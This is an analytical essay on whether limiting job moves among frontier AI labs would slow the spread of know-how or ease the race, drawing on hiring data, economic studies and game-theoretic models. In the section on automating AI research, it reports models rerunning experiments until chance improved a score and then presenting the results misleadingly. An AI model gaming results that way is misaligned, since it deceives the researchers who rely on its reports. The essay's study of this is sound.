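# Whether restraining competition for AI talent would make AI development safer

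## Competition for AI researchers and the proposals to restrain it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete as hard for staff as for customers. They most want researchers and engineers who have experience training very large models. Few people have that experience, and those who do can choose among several employers and often change jobs.

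Competition for AI researchers could affect safety in two ways. Researchers who change labs take with them their know-how about training strong models, including what failed. The bidding for them may also feed the race between labs, in which each lab gains by being first and is tempted to trade safety for speed. A restraint is any rule, contract or agreement that makes it harder or less rewarding for researchers to change labs. The case for a restraint depends on how strong those two effects are and what harm the restraint itself would do.

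### Why labs bid for researchers, and how people move

Much of what a senior researcher brings to a lab can't be found in published papers. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), such people have run very large experiments before, can tell which ideas are worth trying, and can persuade other leading scientists to join them. Because senior researchers attract others, hiring one or two can make others more willing to join a lab, and one prominent departure can lead to more.

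Money matters a great deal to researchers, especially shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their expected stock market listings. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said they also cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some expect AI to automate much of their work soon and want to sell their expertise while it still commands a high price. Some also consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, which matters when assessing what researchers lose if they cannot leave.

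AI researchers change employers in three ways. A rival can hire them directly, they can leave to found a start-up, or a large company can buy their start-up mainly to get its staff (an "acqui-hire"). Noam Shazeer has done all three. He co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and its rivals, and later left to start Character.AI. Google brought him back, with part of his team, in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). In June 2026 he stopped co-leading Gemini, Google's main AI model, and joined OpenAI.

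John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in the same week that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him shortly afterwards. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) described the exits as among several that had raised doubts about Google's ability to stay at the forefront. Losing such prominent researchers thus also damages a lab's standing.

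Anyone designing a restraint has to account for all three routes. A rule against direct hiring would still let Google buy a company or a researcher start one. Investors have made starting a company easy for the most senior researchers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round of his London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence.

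### How many people, and how much movement

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed current figures, which come from the British data company Zeki Data. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information that it compiled in August 2026. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and it may have undercounted because it relied on public information.

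In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two, which was still a net gain. For 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. These ratios are hard to compare because they cover different periods and depend on growth as well as departures. A lab that hires 220 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 22 to 1, while a lab that hires 20 and loses the same number has a ratio of 2 to 1. Research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at DeepMind, so some of the gap must reflect expansion rather than loyalty.

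Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, some to companies of their own. An agreement among the four labs not to hire each other's staff would therefore have covered at most about 60% of these departures. Recruits also do not always stay. Meta soon lost several of the people it hired in its expensive 2025 recruitment drive, some of them to OpenAI.

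Zeki's researchers also noticed that DeepMind's position worsened as the lab tightened its rules on publishing, which had come to include a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. They think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded staff. The timing is weak evidence, because DeepMind was also turning towards commercial products in those years and rivals were offering valuable stock. Still, restricting publication could cause a lab to lose more researchers.

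The group whose know-how matters most is probably far smaller than 20,900, and restraining only that group would be a very different task from restraining all 20,900. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate starts from the 2,708 contributors named in six model reports and allows for companies that publish no such lists. The paper adds that many people believe the critical group numbers only in the hundreds. David Luan, as head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Zeki's count is larger at least partly because it includes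 many kinds of engineer and applied scientist.

### The restraints

Six instruments come into question. They differ in who imposes them and in whom they bind.

| Restraint | What it is | Who imposes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring pact | An agreement between rival labs not to recruit, or not to hire, each other's staff | The labs, jointly | The labs that join; their researchers feel the effect without having agreed to it |
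| Non-compete clause | A contract term that bars a leaver from working for a rival for a set time | The employer, in the employment contract | The researcher |
| Garden leave | A period in which a leaver still draws pay but may not work, for the old employer or a rival | The employer, in the employment contract | The researcher, while the employer must go on paying |
| Trade secret suit | A court claim over the taking of a trade secret: valuable information that a company keeps secret and that the law protects | The former employer, through a court | The leaver, the new employer, or both |
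| State limit on movement | A law or order that forbids certain job moves, or requires permission for them | A government | Researchers and employers within its reach |
| Public talent pool | Government or national-laboratory jobs meant to employ researchers who would otherwise work for frontier labs | A government, as employer and paymaster | Nobody who does not take the job |

The last of these is a restraint only in a loose sense, since it works by making another job more attractive. One frontier lab, Google DeepMind, already uses garden leave for some of its staff in Britain.

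Companies also bring trade secret suits. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. Such a suit is about the taking of information and need not stop anyone from changing jobs, though the fear of one might.

State limits have a partial precedent in the American rule on "deemed exports", which requires a US company to obtain an export license before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person. The rule does not regulate employment, but it may have much the same effect on a foreign researcher whose work requires that technology.

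Hiring pacts are agreements between competitors, so unlike the other instruments, they would face antitrust law, whatever the labs' motives. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, considers a related case, in which rival labs agree to pause developing and releasing models. If a court treated such a pause as a restriction of output, it would hold the pause illegal "per se", that is, without weighing its benefits against its harms.

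### The two safety claims and the four costs

One argument for restraint is that know-how would spread more slowly. A researcher who has watched an expensive training run fail can save the next employer from repeating it. If fewer researchers move, rivals have to find out such things for themselves, and dangerous capabilities stay with fewer developers for longer. This makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time well, because the public gains nothing when a lab merely extends its lead. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the phrase "burning a lead" for a lab that is far enough ahead to slow down and spend time on safety without falling behind.

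The other claim is that restraining hiring would ease the race between labs. When a leading researcher moves to a rival, one lab loses what another gains, so each has a motive to bid for people partly to deny them to its rivals. Labs that no longer feared losing staff this way might feel able to go more slowly. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. But competition for staff is only one source of the fear of falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also cites the money at stake, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to expectations about AI, and the worry that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. A hiring restraint would not reduce either pressure.

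Restraint also has four drawbacks that weigh against these claims. First, it may displace researchers from one lab to another employer, possibly a less careful one. Second, it would protect the labs that already lead the market, because a newcomer that cannot hire experienced people has little chance of catching up. Third, researchers would lose pay and freedom. Fourth, they would lose exit leverage, the influence they have over a lab's conduct because they can credibly threaten to leave. This last drawback is a problem for anyone who supports restraint on safety grounds, since the threat to quit is one of the few ways worried staff can press a lab to be careful.

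### Who has proposed what

Very few people have argued in print for restraining the hiring of AI researchers as a safety measure. Many have argued for slowing AI down, but that does not mean they support hiring limits.

Carlsmith, among others, argues for a slower pace, which he calls capability restraint, because safety work takes time and a developer without enough time at each stage will build systems it cannot control. He distinguishes restraint by a single developer from restraint by several together, and thinks domestic regulation is a comparatively promising way to achieve the second kind. He also warns that collective restraint could concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states.

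Axios' headline calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that this has to be so. Suppose two countries could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush as well. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the advantage of winning may well not be worth that. Each side then wants to do what the other does, so an agreement has some chance of holding without much enforcement. Carlsmith concedes that a party that does not believe in the danger would undermine this. It is doubtful that the same logic applies to labs bidding for staff, because a lab that poaches a researcher benefits at once and bears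 only a small part of any added risk.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made an earlier case for taking slowdown seriously in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which lists ten things that "slowing down AI" might mean in practice. Two concern the spread of knowledge. Labs could publish less of what helps their competitors, and journals could certify a result while withholding its details, roughly as the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. The list also includes paying people to stop advancing AI, but not limiting where researchers may work.

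In July 2026, staff at the labs also asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a fuller scheme that month called "AI 2040: Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes it as delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Plan A's approach to know-how is nearly the opposite of a hiring restraint. It would make nearly all frontier research public, including algorithms and code, and keep back mainly the trained models and part of the training data. Plan A argues that a lab has little to gain from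 racing to a new algorithm if its competitors will see it immediately. It thus gives up the slower spread of know-how to get the calmer race, which suggests that the two safety claims are less compatible than they first appear.

The same authors considered a much harsher arrangement but do not recommend it. Researchers would work inside a secure data center, and nobody could let them leave or send information out, because an algorithm is often simple enough to memorize. This is the most severe limit on movement in any of these proposals.

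Some readers of Plan A replied that it leaves out the strongest available way to slow AI progress, which is to penalize passing new knowledge from one researcher to another and ban the founding of new AI labs. They argue that most progress in AI came from researchers giving their discoveries away, and cite the Transformer paper as their main example. The example supports limits on publication better than limits on hiring, since anyone could read that paper without recruiting its authors.

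Among worked-out plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closest to restraining researchers themselves. Governments that joined the treaty would ban research that materially advances towards superintelligence, as well as teaching, supervising or funding it. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment. The paper cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for the monitoring and for offering incentives alongside penalties. But these measures are meant to enforce a general halt, which would leave no frontier lab for a researcher to join. The plan therefore offers only indirect support to someone who wants the labs to carry on with less poaching.

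Proposals aimed at researchers' jobs are less detailed and mostly voluntary. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes hiring the 1,000 best AI researchers, mentioning pay of $1 million, to work on the safety problem in the expectation that they would fail. Presumably the failure is what would convince researchers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which researchers would stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs promised to do the same. That plan relies on the leverage researchers have because they can leave, so a restraint that made leaving harder could undermine it.

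Contracts that would bind researchers come up mainly in passing, in online discussions of AI risk. One participant wondered about paying researchers to sign a binding promise not to do similar work elsewhere. Another asked whether the ideal would be a single company that hired every capable researcher under strict secrecy and non-compete terms, then closed everything except its legal department. The question was apparently meant to test how far an opponent of open publication would go. A third person replied that they would accept contracts against spreading insights into AI capabilities, but not contracts against criticizing the labs.

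## Estimating how much know-how moves with researchers

A hiring restraint slows the spread of know-how only if rivals have no other way to get it as quickly. Suppose a lab could use a technique three months after hiring someone who knows it, but would otherwise have to wait eight months for somebody to publish it. Preventing the hire then delays the lab by five months. If somebody publishes it after two months instead, preventing the hire causes no delay. The delay is roughly the time it takes to get the know-how by the fastest other route minus the time it takes by hiring, or zero if hiring is slower.

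An estimate therefore needs evidence on how much know-how a recruit adds and how quickly it spreads through other channels. It also has to account for job moves that a restraint would not cover.

### What a recruit brings that a paper does not

华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese news report on the bidding for AI staff, describes what researchers there call the "recipe" for training a model: its size, the proportions of its data mix, the training route and the tricks that matter most. Labs learn most of this by trial and error, and they seldom publish the experiments that fail. One full experiment on a very large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, and sometimes more than 100 million (roughly $14 million).

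Some know-how, such as a data mixture or a learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model), is easy to write down and takes minutes to pass on. Judgment about which results from small test runs will hold up at full scale is much harder to pass on, because it comes from having watched many runs. Limits on job moves restrict the spread of this judgment more than the spread of facts, since facts can leak without anyone changing jobs.

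### Evidence from engineers and patents

Patents list the earlier patents they build on, so economists can check whether a firm draws more on an inventor's past work once it has hired her. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, did this for 3,976 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms. They paired each one with a patent from the same technical class and year whose inventor stayed put. A simple comparison of the pairs would have misled them, because the hiring firms cited their future recruits more often even before the move. They therefore compared changes over time:

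effect of the hire = (change in citations to the recruit's patents) − (change in citations to the paired patents)

On this measure, hiring an inventor raised a firm's use of her earlier patents by about 202%. The absolute numbers are tiny, from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations a year, because they count one firm's citations to one patent. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own patents, and her share stayed high for years. Inventors who had never worked with her accounted for only about a third. Know-how seems to stay largely with the person who brought it, which supports the idea that people are hard to replace as carriers of know-how. Singh and Agrawal concede that their method cannot fully establish cause, since a firm may recruit someone because it already plans to enter her field.

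Plant closures come closer to a natural experiment, because they put inventors out of work for reasons unrelated to the next employer's plans. Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli (2025), in *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation*, used Italian employment and patent records from 1987 to 2008 to follow firms that employed a former colleague of a displaced inventor. Those firms hired more displaced inventors, and their patent applications rose by an average of 0.27 standard deviations over the next five years. Patents filed solely by the recruits' new colleagues also increased. Firms in the same area and industry without such a connection showed no significant change, so a local boom is an unlikely explanation. But the connected establishments had fewer than 500 employees, so one inventor was a large addition.

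The closest case to a race to catch up with the frontier comes from computer chips. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, traced 28 engineers who had patented for American chip firms and later patented for Korean or Taiwanese ones. Their 82 later patents contained 572 citations and cited their old employers significantly more often than a matched set of patents did. They did not cite other firms in the region the engineers had left significantly more often, so the knowledge the engineers carried seems to have been specific to their old employers.

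Interviews and company records show how this worked at Samsung, which entered the memory chip business in 1983. Its Silicon Valley laboratory, staffed with engineers from firms such as IBM and Intel, helped it master a 64K memory chip within six months, although competitors had predicted that it could not produce one within three years. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked overseas.

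Samsung also licensed the 64K design from the American firm Micron, which was reluctant to reveal the important know-how behind it, and learned much about manufacturing from equipment makers. The recruits helped Samsung use what it had bought. This complicates the rule about the fastest remaining channel, because if a lab needs an experienced person to make sense of a published method, blocking the hire also slows what the lab can learn from publications.

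Korea also tried something like a restraint. When Hyundai recruited two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the country's president to step in, and both men returned to Samsung. According to Song and colleagues, some junior engineers who had developed Samsung's most advanced technology moved to Hyundai and LG anyway and led its spread within Korea. Restraining only a few famous researchers might therefore not stop know-how from spreading.

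A companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), found that such moves were more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less committed to its existing technical approaches, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when she worked outside its core business. If the same holds in AI, a move between two leading labs with similar methods transfers less than a move from either of them to a newcomer. Restraining moves among the leaders would then block the less important transfers.

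### AI workers who change companies

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words in titles and descriptions, and found roughly 1.2 million AI workers. They then followed these workers' moves into 3,502 American public companies, 2,189 of which had hired at least one AI worker from another firm.

Their main measure, the "AI pool", is the average share of staff who do AI at the firms a company recruits from, weighted by the share of the company's AI recruits who came from each firm. A company that gets half its AI recruits from a firm where 2% of staff do AI, and half from a firm where 0.4% do, has a pool of 1.2%. They estimate how a company's sales vary with this pool, holding constant its materials, capital, and own AI and other labor.

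The effect is small in absolute terms. The estimate of about 0.005 means a company with a 10% larger pool has about 0.05% higher sales. Earlier studies found an effect four to six times as large for ordinary information technology, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%. Allowing for that difference, Wang and colleagues put the AI effect at two to three times the IT effect. The AI effect came mainly from recruits whose old employers had few layers of management or ran many quick experiments. Recruits from other companies brought little or no measurable gain.

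A well-run company might both sell more and recruit from the best places, which would produce the same pattern without any transfer of know-how. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, since these affect who can move but should not directly affect the hiring company's sales. The resulting estimates had the same sign but were larger, and Wang and colleagues draw conclusions only from the sign.

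The study offers suggestive evidence at best about frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so neither is among the hiring firms, and most of the workers counted were probably applying AI in ordinary businesses rather than training the strongest models. Sales are also a poor guide to dangerous capability. The finding about experimental workplaces may still apply to frontier labs, because their work consists largely of experiments.

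### Meta's recruitment drive

In July 2025 Meta began hiring for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with offers of up to $300 million over four years. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, with key members of his team, and Ruoming Pang, who had overseen Apple's AI models. It also hired OpenAI's Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Elon Musk's company xAI hired more than a dozen of Meta's AI researchers and engineers, and Meta laid off over 600 people from its AI division that October.

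The new unit's first family of models, Muse Spark, appeared in the spring of 2026. Its fourth release, Muse Spark 1.3, was out by September 2 and scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it third overall, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The version tested was available only to Meta's partners.

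On October 12 Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art performance on tasks in which a model acts as an agent for its user. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, whose scale had changed since September. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gives the rivals' scores at launch as 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 56 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave the standard Muse Wonder a score of 44 and the new low-cost Muse Ember the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task.

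Meta thus took about fourteen months from the start of the drive to reach third place. The recruits very likely helped, but Meta was also spending enormous sums on computing power and already had a large AI staff. Wei and Chung are skilled researchers who would have been useful to Meta even if they had forgotten everything specific to OpenAI, and nobody outside Meta can say how much of their value came from what they remembered of OpenAI's methods. Separating the effect of hiring from that of computing power would require a company that bought as many chips but hired nobody from its rivals, and there is no obvious candidate. The case does show that a very rich company, free to hire, can join the leading group in little more than a year.

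### Recipes moving between Chinese labs

The Chinese evidence is more specific about what moved. Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pre-training at Alibaba (the initial training of models that handle images and video as well as text), joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. 华尔街见闻 credits him with a rapid advance in ByteDance's multimodal work, which became the basis of its successful video model, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as an author on the technical report for its K3 model. He worked mainly on training the model to write code as an agent, which was one of Zhipu's strengths.

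In both cases, the company improved at what its recruit had done elsewhere, as one would expect if the recruit had brought the know-how along. But the sourcing is fairly weak, since it comes largely from unnamed insiders and headhunters, and headhunters profit from the belief that one hire can close a gap. ByteDance also has the computing power and video data that a model like Seedance needs, so the hire may not account for all of its improvement.

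One headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, which is close to David Luan's estimate for frontier models. Such a small group is easy for a rival to list. An employee of one large Chinese company described trying to hire a competitor's ten most important people one by one, and offering to find investors for those who would rather start a company.

Know-how also leaks before anyone moves. Some candidates explain in job interviews how their team does things, and according to the report, interviews are the most frequent leak of technical detail. A restraint that takes effect only when someone resigns cannot stop this. ByteDance's defense against departures may also spread know-how. Its AI unit, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025, and one employee says that it keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that either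 can replace the other. This means that roughly twice as many people know each recipe.

### Other channels, and how long a lead lasts

Know-how and capability also spread in ways that restraints on hiring would not affect. Labs publish papers, and some release a model's trained parameters, called open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, and so copy much of the stronger model's behavior without learning how its makers built it. Spies or insiders can steal weights, code or records of experiments. Two teams working on the same problem also often find the same solution independently, and a team that knows a rival has succeeded has reason to think the problem is worth its time.

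A paper gives a rival a method, while open weights and distillation give it a working model but little of the judgment needed to build the next one. This matters for safety because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only the model. The research group Epoch AI recently had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it built working exploits for six versions for about $1,000 each. Anyone who downloads the model gets that ability without hiring researchers.

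Current leads are short. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 did about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gaps among the leading labs are even smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's general capabilities index that month, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, and by November 11 Claude Fable 5.2 had passed all three.

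These figures give a rough upper limit on how long a hiring restraint could delay a rival. If a recruit needs three months to become useful, and a comparable model is free to download after six or seven months, stopping the hire delays the rival's access to that capability by three or four months. The three months is an assumption, and it is too long for a recruit who brings only a fact or two.

The ceiling could rise if the restraint also slowed the developers of open models, some of whom may also depend on experienced recruits. Chinese companies do hire from the American frontier labs. Wu Yonghui, who runs ByteDance's Seed, was a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Meta's switch from its open Llama models to proprietary ones also removes one source of free models, so the remaining channels, including hiring, matter more. But part of the lag has nothing to do with know-how. Bogaart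 and colleagues note that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese lab short of chips would remain behind even if it knew every American technique.

### What happens as AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that know-how is still held mainly by human researchers. If AI systems could invent and test training methods by themselves, a lab would have less need to recruit people who know its rivals' methods. To test how close that is, Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen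 the paper describing that method or had access to the internet.

Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Both models also repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and presented the results misleadingly. A lab relying on them would have needed experienced people to notice these problems.

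Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper's results, even though they had probably been trained on the paper and retained its details. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. So for now, a rival cannot rely on giving its AI agents a leaked or published method instead of hiring someone who has made such methods work. However, the test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving very quickly.

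Other tests show the same gap but suggest it lies more in judgment than in engineering. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected the results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports a similar shortfall in November 2026, when five models missed the target on 25 research problems that required them to design their own experiments and measures of success.

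If this pattern continues, the know-how of people who mainly write and run code will lose value first, while a small group with good judgment about what to try will become more valuable. A restraint covering all technical staff would then restrict many people whose departure would hardly matter. When agents run the experiments, more of the record of what failed may sit in the lab's files and in later models trained on them, and less in researchers' memories. A rival could then learn more by stealing those files than by hiring the person who supervised the work.

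Nobody knows how soon this will happen. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by the end of 2027. That is high enough that a restraint justified by researchers' know-how should have an expiry date, or at least a review within a year or two.

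## Testing whether slower spread of know-how makes the race safer

Whether a few months' delay makes AI safer depends on what the labs do with the time. Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of developers who must choose between safety and speed. None includes a hiring restraint, so applying the models to one means guessing which part it would change.

### Whether a longer lead makes the leader careful

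The model most favorable to restraint is also the oldest. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = capability − safety level

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 thus runs a 30% risk of disaster.

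The model uses "enmity" for how much a team minds losing. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and

winner's safety level = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% risk. At enmity 0.5 the same leads give risks of 60% and zero. On this scale, a lead of 1 is as large as the advantage a team would gain by abandoning all precautions.

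The formula comes from the second team's incentive to undercut the leader on safety. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can then win by choosing a level just under 0.3, which gives it about a 30% chance of success, while losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety level to 0.2, because the second team would then need a level below zero to overtake it.

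*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and describes capability as the speed that a firm's talent, money and other resources would allow. On that reading, the leader takes more risks when it loses an important researcher to the second lab, and a restraint that prevents the move lowers the risk. But the same restraint stops the leader from lengthening its lead by hiring the second lab's researchers. In Zeki's data on people leaving DeepMind, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies whose models tied for first on Epoch's index in October. Blocking those moves would, if anything, have kept Google closer to the front, and in this model the danger is greater when a challenger is closer.

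A restraint also tends to preserve whatever lead exists when it begins. If two labs are tied for first, there is no lead to preserve, and the formula gives a risk of nearly 100%. That figure should not be taken literally, but it shows that the argument works only after one lab has pulled ahead by other means.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe partly contradict the idea that longer leads are safer. They model two states that learn about a technology over time and can either wait until they understand it or deploy it early. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the trailing state is only somewhat behind, it gambles on a less safe version. They compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting corners. In this case, the shared risk falls when the trailing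 state catches up.

Commercial rivals usually survive coming second, so enmity between American labs is probably moderate. It may be higher between American and Chinese developers. If so, a restraint that kept a capable Chinese lab slightly behind could provoke the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe.

### What researchers reveal about their old labs

A researcher who changes employers also brings knowledge of the old lab's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is close behind has the most reason to cut corners. They find that the danger is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. These findings would count in favor of restraint, although no restraint could stop labs from knowing their own progress.

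Their result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a probability:

chance of winning = exp(m × own score) ÷ [exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score)]

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 0, the winner is decided by chance. If m is 6, a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. When competitors know each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less, while those who are close reduce their precautions sharply. Overall, this open knowledge is safer than each side knowing only its own position, except when a small advantage is very decisive. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), reports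 a simulation with enmity at 0.9 in which open knowledge was more dangerous only when m was above 6.

The development of the atomic bomb shows how ignorance about a rival can drive a race. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The lead changes hands within weeks and customers can switch models, which suggests that a small lead doesn't matter much. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as many frontier models are. The race would also become more decisive if AI began to speed up its own development so much that other labs could no longer catch the leader. Until then, keeping labs ignorant of one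 another probably makes the race slightly more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. Dropping the assumption fits AI better, since a lab in fifth place can still release a model that helps people attack computer systems. A restraint that gave the leader more room for caution would do nothing to prevent such a release.

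In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study whether two profit-seeking firms would ever choose to slow down. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

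A restraint that slowed the follower could lengthen the leader's pause, but it would give a leader that thinks the danger is low no reason to pause. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to slow down together when each can hide its newest capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a larger lead before its rival can respond. Researchers who change jobs can reveal these secrets, so restricting their moves would leave labs more dependent on formal monitoring.

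### The number of labs and what each can spend

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people). In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

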